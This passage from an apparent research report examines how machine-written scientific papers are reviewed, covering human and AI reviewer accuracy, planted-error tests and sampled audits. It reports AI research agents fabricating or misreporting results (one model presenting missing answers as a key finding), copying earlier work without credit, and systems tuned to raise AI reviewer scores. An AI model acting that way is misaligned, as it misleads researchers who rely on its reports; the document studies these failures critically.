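| Spurious novelty | The paper presents a known result as new | 5 | 1 |

The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Nobody gave an 8 or a 10, and 17.7% of reviews gave a 6. *FARS* reports that 16 of the 140 papers (11.4%) reached a mean of 6, but 14 of these had only one review. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, only two reached that mean.

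Part of this gap comes from the number of reviews each paper received. No reviewer gave a rating above 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, and each extra review could only lower its chances. The 11.4% would have been smaller if every paper had received three reviews. But a conference might well accept a paper with ratings of 6, 6 and 4, so the count of two in 95 relies on a strict standard.

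That arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Reviewers gave a 6 to 14 of the 45 papers with a single review (31%), but in only 15% of their reviews of the other papers. Reviewers chose which papers to review, so they may have picked ones they expected to like, but the data don't show why this would affect the papers with one review most.

Reviewers recorded integrity violations in 39 papers, or 27.9%. They reported these violations in 47 reviews, so more than one reviewer reported a violation in at most eight papers. Reviewers with the same files apparently often missed different problems or disagreed about what counted as a violation. *FARS* describes the most serious failures as "reliably caught", but nobody can know what share the reviewers found without an independent count of all the failures.

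The violations were concentrated in low-rated papers, appearing in 43.5% of reviews with a rating of 0 and 2.0% of reviews with a rating of 6. Higher-rated papers may still contain violations that reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds a fabricated number will lower the rating, and one who likes a paper may stop looking through its logs.

Contribution had the strongest correlation with the overall rating (0.74), followed by soundness (0.65) and presentation (0.45). Presentation had the highest average score (2.46), followed by soundness (2.15) and contribution (2.00). The developers conclude that these papers need better content more than better writing. That is probably right, although one person gave all the scores in each review, so a general impression of the paper would raise all three correlations.

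The most common complaint was too little evidence. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, including every review that gave a score of 6, most often because the paper tested too few datasets or settings.

The study has several weaknesses as a measurement. The developer recruited the reviewers, and two of the study's authors are among them. In 74.5% of reviews, the reviewer reported using an AI model, mostly to polish the language or summarize the paper, but a summary can influence what a reviewer notices. The reviewers also saw no human-written papers for comparison and had special instructions for short papers, so a score of 3.17 here does not mean the same as a 3.17 at ICLR.

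### A blinded comparison with published papers

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts in medical AI rated 20 papers on detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The researchers' system had written five of the papers, and the other 15 were human-written papers from three conferences. The researchers had removed the original fonts and layouts to hide where the papers came from.

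The experts scored each paper from 1 to 5 on novelty, coherence, coverage of experiments, clarity and reproducibility. The machine-written papers scored about as well as the published ones on most scales and slightly worse on coverage (3.44 versus 3.68).

Five papers on a single task are too few to show that the two groups are equal. The blinding may also have been incomplete, since the researchers favored highly cited human papers, which specialists could recognize even without the layout. More fundamentally, none of the five scales measures whether the conclusions are right or whether they matter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system's methods do not reach the state of the art and that its experiments are limited, but a paper with these faults can still be coherent, clear and detailed.

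### Graders who have done the work themselves

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders know the question unusually well because they have spent months on it.

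The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about the shift detector. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

| Score from the original authors | Personas | Shift detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
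| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early hypotheses resembled ones the graders had considered themselves. But the agents were poor judges of how much evidence was enough. They rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then wrote up the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

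The graders had worked on these questions themselves, and someone who had not might have missed how weak the tests were. But they knew that a machine had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were coauthors of the study. The core team discloses that some of its members publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, the study documents specific faults that others can check, and a rerun of the shift-detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults. The study covers only two questions, and stronger models have appeared since.

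Epoch AI has tested some of those newer models on its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of items met on the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why a score of 65% is still a failure. The items a model meets may be the easier ones, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake in the rest. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion was wrong, even though every number in the report could be traced to a real run.

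In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The exercise used separate tasks rather than whole papers, and the tasks reflect what one organization wants from its staff.

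### How far reviewers agree

For the 95 FARS papers with several reviews, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 2.0 points, or one step on the scale. The two ratings were identical for 28.4% of papers, one step apart for 47.4%, two steps apart for 20.0%, and three steps apart for 4.2%.

A one-step difference is weak evidence of agreement, because most ratings were between 2 and 6 and even unrelated ratings would often be similar. Shuffling all 282 ratings among the papers at random would give an average difference of about 2.3 points, so the reviewers agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. This may be partly because all the papers came from one system and varied less in quality than ordinary submissions do.

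Conference reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. *FARS*, which compares its own reviewers with these committees, reports that the committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58 and that they reached opposite decisions on 23% of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

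These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. When the committees disagree on 23% of the papers, each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects, which is nearly half of what it accepts. Two committees that chose a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the actual committees had a kappa of about 0.39.

A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of a machine-written paper's quality. The clear rejections in the shadow evaluations are more convincing because the graders gave reasons that others can check.

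### How many errors reviewers find

Reviewers can agree with each other and still miss the same mistake. To measure how many mistakes they miss, researchers insert errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers report. The best-known experiments come from the BMJ, a medical journal. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper, and the 221 reviewers who responded mentioned an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent about 600 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors per paper, and training made little difference.

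Individual reviewers thus found between a quarter and a third of the errors. Three reviewers who each find 30% independently would together find about 66%, since 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. In practice they find less, because some errors are much easier to spot than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones.

These reviewers were reading about clinical trials and had only the manuscript. A reviewer who also has the code and logs should find more of the faults that are visible in those files, as the model judge did in the tests by Luo's team. But nobody has published a comparable experiment in which experts with full access to the files search machine-written papers for inserted errors. It would be fairly easy to run, because the organizers could corrupt a number, a baseline or a data split in a project known to be sound. Until someone runs it, we can infer little about how many errors a paper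 contains from a review that reports none.

### Blinding, rubrics and the number of reviewers

Blinding prevents reviewers from judging a paper by its origin. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the paper may look harder for invented results, or may be impressed that a machine could write it at all. In the BMJ experiment, hiding the authors' identities did not help reviewers find more errors, so the main benefit of blinding is to reduce bias in the ratings.

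Reviewers who see an agent's code and logs cannot be blinded to authorship, because the logs reveal that the author is an AI system. A two-stage review avoids most of this problem. Reviewers first rate the manuscript alone, mixed with human papers on similar topics, and the organizer records the scores. The reviewers then receive the code and logs and may revise their ratings. The change in ratings also shows how much the manuscript had misled them.

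A rubric is a written guide to what each score means. It reduces disagreements that arise when one reviewer takes "contribution" to mean novelty and another takes it to mean usefulness. Under a good rubric, reviewers score soundness, novelty and importance separately and give reasons that someone else can check. For novelty, they would name the closest earlier work and explain how the paper differs from it. But a questionable rule in a rubric can shift all the scores in the same direction. The FARS study's rule against penalizing short papers is reasonable for measuring whether a small claim holds up, but scores given under it would be a misleading guide to whether a conference would accept the paper.

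Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a bias they share. If each rating has a random error with standard deviation σ, and all reviewers overrate the paper by b, the typical error of the average of n ratings is

√(b² + σ²/n).

The FARS ratings suggest a σ of roughly 1.5 points. Suppose also that fluent writing makes every reviewer overrate the paper by 1 point.

| Reviewers | Random error alone | Typical error with the shared bias |
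|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

Adding two reviewers to a single reviewer helps a good deal, but going from nine to 100 hardly helps at all. It would be much better to spend the extra time checking the code or rerunning the experiment.

The NeurIPS correlation gives a rough idea of how many reviewers a reliable score needs. If each committee's score was the average of four reviewers, a correlation of 0.58 between the averages implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two individual reviewers. Raising the correlation between averages to 0.8 would take about 12 reviewers per paper. Few organizers can get that many reviewers for every paper, but they rarely need to. To compare two systems, they can average scores across many papers with two or three reviewers each, because the random errors of individual reviews largely cancel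 out.

### Searching for earlier work

To judge novelty, a reviewer has to know what already exists, and a program can help by searching for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-step method from 2025.

1. It retrieves papers that resemble the new idea.
2. It ranks them by how closely they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application.
3. A language model compares the idea with the top ten papers, guided by examples that experts have labeled, and decides whether it is novel.

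The method agreed with experts on 81% of the 32 ideas set aside for testing, with a kappa of 0.59. With so few ideas, the true rate could be from about 65% to 91%. The developers also tested it on 58 ideas known not to be novel, which measures how well the method recognizes old ideas but not how often it labels new ones as old.

More elaborate methods do not necessarily work better. One system separately compares an idea's problem, method and findings with earlier work. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.384 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas, almost the same as the 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model.

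These searches fail in several ways. The earlier paper may use different terms, especially if it comes from another field. It may be behind a paywall, and Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what counts as new if agents cannot read part of the literature. Or the search may find the paper, but the model may not recognize the same idea in it. Beel's team found that the first version of The AI Scientist classified micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as novel.

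If the program reports that an idea is old, it can name the earlier paper, and an expert can check the verdict by reading that paper in an hour. A verdict that the idea is new is harder to confirm, because it means only that the program found no match. Automated search is therefore good for giving reviewers a short list of papers to compare, but its "novel" verdicts deserve little weight on their own.

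### Unacknowledged reuse of earlier work

Experts can also fail to recognize old ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, with 104 researchers and 49 proposals in each group, in which raters judged AI-generated ideas to be more novel than human ones. The raters did not know who had written the proposals, and the organizers had made the writing style uniform. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the AI system chose from many candidates while each person contributed one idea.

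*All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to assume that a machine-written research document might copy earlier work and to look for the source. The experts judged that 24% of the 50 documents either paraphrased an existing paper, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases. None of the documents acknowledged the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding such copying because they mostly compare wording, and the documents had reworded the ideas.

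The two findings are compatible. A rater who has never read the source will find a good paraphrase of it novel. The instructions matter too, because searching for one matching paper is a more definite task than judging originality overall. Few reviewers have time to search the literature properly for every paper they read. These factors may also explain why spurious novelty came up in only five of the 282 FARS reviews, even though reviewers criticized the work's novelty or contribution in 37.6% of them.

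The 24% comes from particular systems from around 2024, so it isn't a reliable estimate for current ones. Copying an idea differs from fabricating a result because the copied method may still work. The harm is that the paper adds less than it claims and the people who had the idea get no credit.

### Why importance may show only later

A paper's soundness and novelty depend on facts that already exist when a reviewer reads it, even if those facts are hard to establish. Its importance depends partly on what happens afterwards. A training method may become important because someone builds a larger model that needs it, or useless because the field moves to a different kind of model.

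Evidence from human papers suggests that reviewers are poor at predicting a paper's later impact. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed papers from a two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2014 for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, and some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The accepted papers had a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, but the result is still a reason not to read much into the difference between a 6 and an 8.

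Novelty is not a good substitute for importance. In a set of machine-learning competitions that Zhang and colleagues describe, AI models rated how innovative each method was, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with how much the method improved performance. The models may still have judged novelty correctly, since a new method does not necessarily work well.

Citations are the usual measure of a paper's later use, but they take years to accumulate and favor popular topics. Machine-written papers could also easily inflate them by citing one another in large numbers. Better signs of use are other researchers adopting the method, building on the code, or dropping a planned experiment because of a negative result. An organizer could ask reviewers to predict such events, for example whether anyone outside the developer's group will use the method within a year, and then check the predictions.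 Over time, this would show which reviewers judge importance well.

The FARS papers date from early 2026, so it is too soon to measure their use. The amount of new work also makes it harder to evaluate. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of agents work for a few weeks on optimization and physical science, and estimated that a full review of the results would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but could not yet tell how much of the rest was correct, new or useful.

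## AI reviewers as substitutes for expert reviewers

An AI reviewer is an AI model, or a system built on one, that writes a full peer review with scores. It takes minutes per paper, so anyone who trusted its judgments could use it to review every machine-written paper without recruiting experts.

### How an AI reviewer reaches a score

The reviewer built into The AI Scientist is typical. Lu and colleagues describe four steps.

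1. The model receives the paper and the guidelines that NeurIPS gives its human reviewers.
2. It writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, then scores soundness, presentation and contribution and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10.
3. It repeats this until there are five independent reviews.
4. The model takes the role of area chair, the person who settles disagreements between reviewers, and turns the five reviews into one review and a decision.

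Combining reviews seems to help. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), ensembles consistently predicted conference decisions better than single AI reviewers did.

Some AI reviewers also search the literature. The reviewer described in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) searches more than a million preprints for related work before it assesses novelty. It ignores anything published less than three months before the submission, because without this cutoff it criticized authors for not citing work that did not exist yet. Converting the LaTeX source to plain text broke the tables and made the reviewer misreport numbers, so the team had it read the PDF through text recognition instead, although the LaTeX source was safer for checking references.

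### Calibration against past decisions

ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions, so developers can run an AI reviewer on old submissions and compare its results with the published ones. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested the system's first reviewer, which used GPT-4o, this way on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. With the acceptance threshold at a score of 6, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for human reviewers.

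Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. It corrects for conferences rejecting most submissions. If a conference rejects 65% of papers, a reviewer that rejects everything has an ordinary accuracy of 65% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

Lu and colleagues tested a later reviewer in the same way, including on papers from 2025 whose outcomes the model could not have seen in training. The figures for human reviewers come from the NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

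| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the conference accepted | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 48% | 17% | 0.66 |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 0.69 |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 0.66 |

The AI reviewer and the human committee both scored 0.66, but they made opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. This difference matters a great deal when most papers in a batch are weak. Suppose 10 of 100 machine-written papers meet a conference's standard. At the 2025 rates, the AI reviewer would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of its acceptances would be right. The human committee would accept about 5 of them and 15 of the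 others, so about a quarter of its acceptances would be right.

Calibration also applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. *GUIDE* (2025) ran The AI Scientist's reviewer with three other models on papers from ICLR 2025, and the reviewer matched between 41% and 61% of the conference's decisions. If the test set had the conference's 32% acceptance rate, rejecting every paper would have matched 68%. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, tended to reject every paper. Vats and colleagues found that their own reviewer matched 76% of decisions with one model and 67% with another.

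### Why this may not carry over to machine-written papers

Predicting past conference decisions is a weak test of whether an AI reviewer can detect invented results, because human conference papers rarely report experiments that nobody ran. A reviewer that treated every reported number as true could still predict the decisions fairly well. It could also rely on signs of effort, such as careful prose and a full set of ablations, that a machine can easily produce. The decisions are also a noisy standard, since two human committees reach opposite verdicts on 23% of papers.

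*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel et al., 2025) describes an early trial in which the first reviewer, which could not interpret figures or tables, recommended rejecting all seven machine-written manuscripts. Rejection may have been right in every case, but the trial was not very informative because the recommendations did not separate the four manuscripts with wrong or invented numbers from the other three.

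The same problem affects the finding by Lu and colleagues that The AI Scientist's papers improve with each generation of models. Their evidence is scores from an AI reviewer that they had validated only on human-written papers. The papers probably did improve, but some of the rise in scores could come from better writing.

### Scientists assess the reviews of 82 papers

The best evidence for AI reviewers concerns their criticisms, not their verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose reviews and pre-review versions were public. Three AI reviewers examined each paper's pre-review version, supplementary files and any submitted code, and each listed up to five criticisms.

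Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and then whether it came with enough evidence. The last column below gives the share that was correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
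|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance.

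The AI reviewers could list only five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and the top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. The limit may also have raised the share of AI criticisms that met the standards, since a reviewer who can list only five should leave out the minor ones. However, this effect may have been small. When Kim and colleagues later let GPT-5.4 list fifteen criticisms, the share that an AI judge rated as meeting the standards stayed at about 95%.

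In their comments, the scientists most often praised the AI reviewers' scrutiny of statistics and methods, followed by their inspection of code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the source code and found that the text left the form of the central formula unclear. The scientist who rated this criticism said that checking code would take too much time to do regularly.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce a fit, although laboratories like CERN normally keep that material internal. The AI reviewers also made excessive demands and overlooked material in the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-pollution study had not corrected a known bias in its models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

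The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When the researchers paired criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper, both criticisms made essentially the same point in 21% of the pairs from AI reviewers, compared with 3% of the pairs from humans. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so an ensemble of AI reviewers misses many of the same points as a single one. But no human raised 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks worthwhile.

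All of these papers were written by people and eventually published. The study shows that AI reviewers can criticize real research well, but it did not test whether they can recognize a paper that should be rejected.

### Three models score 75 machine-written papers

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reviewers of 75 machine-written papers, which they scored from 1 to 5. Five systems, including FARS, had each written one paper for each of the same 15 proposals.

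Gemini and Claude both scored FARS papers clearly higher than papers from the other systems. Each gave FARS papers an average of 2.47, while Gemini gave the lowest possible score to 59 of the 60 other papers and Claude gave it to all 60. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which the study treats as validation of automated review. GPT-5.4 gave a 2 to most papers from every system, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with those of the other two models.

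The 0.907 mostly reflects the gap between FARS and everything else. Among the 15 FARS papers alone, the published scores from Gemini and Claude have a correlation of about 0.17. Gemini gave one paper on uncertainty a 4, while the other two models gave it a 2. A paper on explanations of attention got a 1 from Gemini and a 3 from Claude. The models showed some agreement on the top papers, since Gemini and Claude both gave at least a 3 to each of the three that GPT-5.4 rated highest.

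AI reviewers can apparently distinguish batches of papers that differ greatly in quality, but this study gives little reason to trust them to rank papers within a batch. No human experts scored the papers, so even the large gap between batches has not been independently confirmed. The comparison was also uneven, because the proposals came from FARS itself and the other systems used the older GPT-4o. In addition, for both versions of The AI Scientist, a language model had merged three separate papers into one, which could easily have made the result less coherent.

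### Accepted papers with unsupported claims

In MLReplicate, Gaddipati and colleagues submitted 37 machine-written papers to the automated review of a conference for AI scientists. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and the process accepted 10. Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in work from all four systems with accepted papers. Their average ratings were between reject and borderline reject.

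The experts knew that the papers were machine-written, which may have made them stricter. They also reviewed only the accepted papers, so the study can show wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections. Across the ten papers, the overall ratings from experts and AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.29, but with so few papers the true value could be from about −0.4 to 0.8. The correlations for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84) were much higher. If larger samples show similar correlations, the AI reviewers' main fault may be leniency, which a higher acceptance threshold could partly correct.

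The human reviewers, who had only the manuscripts, rated CycleResearcher's papers slightly above those of the other systems, although it runs no experiments.

### Planted errors barely change the score

To see how a score responds to known errors, Nguyen and Bagci changed 60 recent papers in four ways. Three sizes of Claude 5.5 reviewed every version and estimated its percentile among submissions. The first four rows show how far the average percentile fell.

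| Change to the paper | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number made wrong | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five numbers made wrong | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| The same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Experiments and all tables removed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average difference between two reviews of the unchanged paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. This doesn't show that the reviewers noticed the errors, because the count includes reviews that merely repeated a wrong number in their summary. Scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100, so the errors had little effect on them even if every reviewer noticed.

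The study's preregistered main test was inconclusive. It was meant to check whether five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score by the same amount as five deleted ones, to within 3 points. A reviewer counted only if removing all the evidence lowered the score by at least 10 points, and no reviewer met that condition.

The small drops in score for wrong numbers are partly defensible, because each wrong number contradicted the rest of the paper and could pass for a typing error, which a human reviewer might also forgive. It is much harder to excuse the result in the fourth row, where Haiku gave papers about the same score after their experiments and all their tables were removed.

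The models could find the errors when they had a correct version for comparison, which a reviewer of a new paper lacks. In a pilot that showed them both versions side by side, they preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs.

Fabricated papers are a more serious test of AI reviewers. Liu and colleagues report in BadScientist (2026) that AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them.

### Optimizing for the score

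A developer can have a system revise its papers until an AI reviewer's score stops rising, or train the system on the scores. Some of the resulting changes will improve the research, but others will only raise the score, and readers can't tell from the score alone which kind were made.

Liu and colleagues use a game-theory model to examine where this could lead. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory research. Reviewers, human or AI, choose between checking carefully and judging quickly by outward signs of quality. In the example, acceptance is worth 1 to the author, so the author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work.

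| Type of work | Cost | Payoff under careful review | Payoff under quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.1 | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If a share y of reviews is quick, designing work for acceptance has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4y, so it is the better choice for authors once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers prefer quick assessment once more than half of authors work this way, because papers that take little effort to produce increase reviewers' workload. When both thresholds are passed, each group's choice strengthens the other's reason to continue.

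The venue still accepts 65% of submissions afterwards, so its statistics look normal. But if a paper designed for acceptance has only 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

The numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues did not train or revise any system. The result also depends on the assumption that quick review disfavors exploratory work. They cite some evidence for this from a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people were more likely to select the proposals they had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not.

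Experiments with real revisions have had milder results. Vats and colleagues had an AI system revise 30 human-written ICLR papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds of AI review. The system could change the code and run new experiments. The average score from the AI reviewer guiding the revisions rose from 5.37 to 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. The average from a separate Stanford AI reviewer, whose reviews the system never saw, rose by 0.65. Part of the improvement may have suited only the guiding reviewer, but the two reviewers may also use the scale differently.

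Both gains use each paper's highest-scoring revision, which exaggerates them. If a reviewer's scores for equally good versions varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of five scores would beat the average by about 0.6 points by chance. But the Stanford reviewer's scores rose over successive rounds, so some of the gain is probably real. According to the guiding reviewer, the revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. No human experts scored the revised papers.

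Nguyen and Bagci found the same kind of score inflation. Their program kept the best of three candidate revisions in each of four rounds, and one writing agent's score rose by about 6 points. Fresh reviews of the first and last drafts showed no reliable gain. The share of wrong numbers did not consistently rise, so optimizing for the score wasted effort here but did not clearly make the papers less accurate.

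Training on an AI reviewer's scores may have stronger effects than a few rounds of revision. CycleResearcher was trained this way, and its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated reviews, slightly above the 5.24 for human preprints. In the comparison of 75 papers, Gemini and Claude gave all 15 CycleResearcher papers the lowest possible score. The two evaluations used different papers and scales, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is consistent with CycleResearcher having learned to satisfy one reviewer.

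### Giving reviewers the files, or asking only for comments

Most of the unfavorable results come from AI reviewers that scored a manuscript without seeing the code or logs. Access to these clearly helps them detect particular faults, as the tests by Luo's team showed. Claude Opus 5.5 took off about 3 points for five wrong numbers as a reviewer, but caught 12 of 16 real errors as an auditor with access to the repository.

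But the auditor was also given different instructions: to recompute every number. Nobody has separated the effect of the files from the effect of the instructions, or shown that a reviewer with the files would lower its score for the faults it found. Nguyen and Bagci have not yet tried giving a reviewer the results of their number check. Judges with access to the files can still disagree. A second model judge passed twice as many of the open-problem submissions on integrity as the official one did.

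Another option is to use AI reviewers only for comments, and the evidence for this use is stronger. Vats and colleagues checked the objections about novelty that remained after the last revision. Fourteen of these objections cited earlier papers, and all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. Papers revised in response to AI reviews also improved more than papers the system revised by repeatedly reviewing itself with a fixed prompt, but the scores came from the same reviewer that guided the revisions.

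Someone still has to filter the comments. If 86% of them are correct, as with GPT-5.2, and errors are independent, about 45% of reviews with four comments will contain at least one incorrect comment. A human author can usually dismiss such a comment in a minute, but an AI research system may change a sound experiment in response.

Comments are also hard to use as a measure of quality. In the study by Kim and colleagues, every AI review made two to five criticisms, although all 82 papers were good enough to publish in a *Nature* journal. The number of comments mostly reflects what the prompt asked for. An expert would have to confirm each fault and judge how much it matters before the comments could count for or against a paper.

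## Combining automatic checks with sampled audits

An organizer can use a small number of expert audits to correct the results of automatic checks on a whole batch. Suppose the organizer has 200 machine-written papers, automatic checks that run on all of them, and money for 30 audits and 10 reruns.

A paper counts as faulty if an expert with access to its files would find an error that overturns a main result. The checks flag 60 papers (30%) and pass the other 140.

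### Auditing papers that passed

The organizer randomly picks 15 flagged papers and 15 of the 140 that passed for the experts to audit. Auditing only flagged papers would show how many flags were right, but it would not reveal faulty papers among those that passed.

| Group | Papers | Audited | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 15 | 12 | 48 |
| Passed | 140 | 15 | 1 | 9 |

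The experts found 13 faulty papers in 30, or 43%. That is too high for the batch, because flagged papers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the batch. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives

0.3 × 12/15 + 0.7 × 1/15 = 0.287,

or about 57 faulty papers. The margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way. If the organizer ignored the flags and picked papers at random from the whole batch, it would take about 50 audits to be as precise.

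The papers audited within each group have to be chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what audited labels prove on their own from what can be estimated when the sample is random. The 30 verdicts alone show only that between 13 and 183 of the 200 papers are faulty, because the other 170 were not audited. An audit limited to one group describes only that group. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSurvey-Bench, a test of machine-written literature surveys, audited the evidence only in surveys that had already scored highly.

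Checking only the items that an automatic review flags can understate the error rate. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a language model wrote product labels and a panel of models reviewed them. Counting only the errors among labels that the panel disputed gave an error rate of 7.4%. Experts then checked 400 undisputed labels and found 12 wrong, which raised the estimate to 9.5%.

Estimating the share of faulty papers that the checks catch requires the same weighting. The checks had flagged 12 of the 13 faulty papers that the experts found, which gives an unweighted estimate of 92%. The weighted estimate is 48 out of 57, or 84%. Medical researchers call this distortion partial verification bias, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains. The correction is unreliable when auditors find few missed cases, a problem that *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias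 in diagnostic studies are inadequate* examines. If the experts had found two faulty papers among the 15 that passed, instead of one, the weighted estimate would have been 72%. If they had found none, it would have been 100%.

### Using the ten reruns

Reruns can find faults that the experts missed, so the organizer picks ten of the 14 papers that passed both the checks and the expert audits and has them rerun. These 14 represent about 131 papers in the batch. If one rerun fails and an expert traces the failure to the paper, the estimated number of faulty papers rises by about 13, from 57 to 70. If all ten succeed, up to 26% of those 131 papers could still fail.

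Lin and colleagues use a different order in PaperDoctor, which runs high-priority experiments first, evaluations before training, and experiments that are ready before those that are blocked. This is a good way to find important errors on a small budget. But it favors easy experiments, so the success rate of the experiments it runs doesn't apply to the rest of the batch.

### Correcting the share of flagged papers

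If someone has already measured how often the checks err, the organizer can estimate the share of faulty papers from the flags alone. The formula has four terms:

- p is the true share of faulty papers.
- q is the share that the checks flag.
- Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of faulty papers that the checks flag.
- Specificity is the share of sound papers that they pass.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two sources of flags, which are faulty papers caught and sound papers wrongly flagged:

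q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

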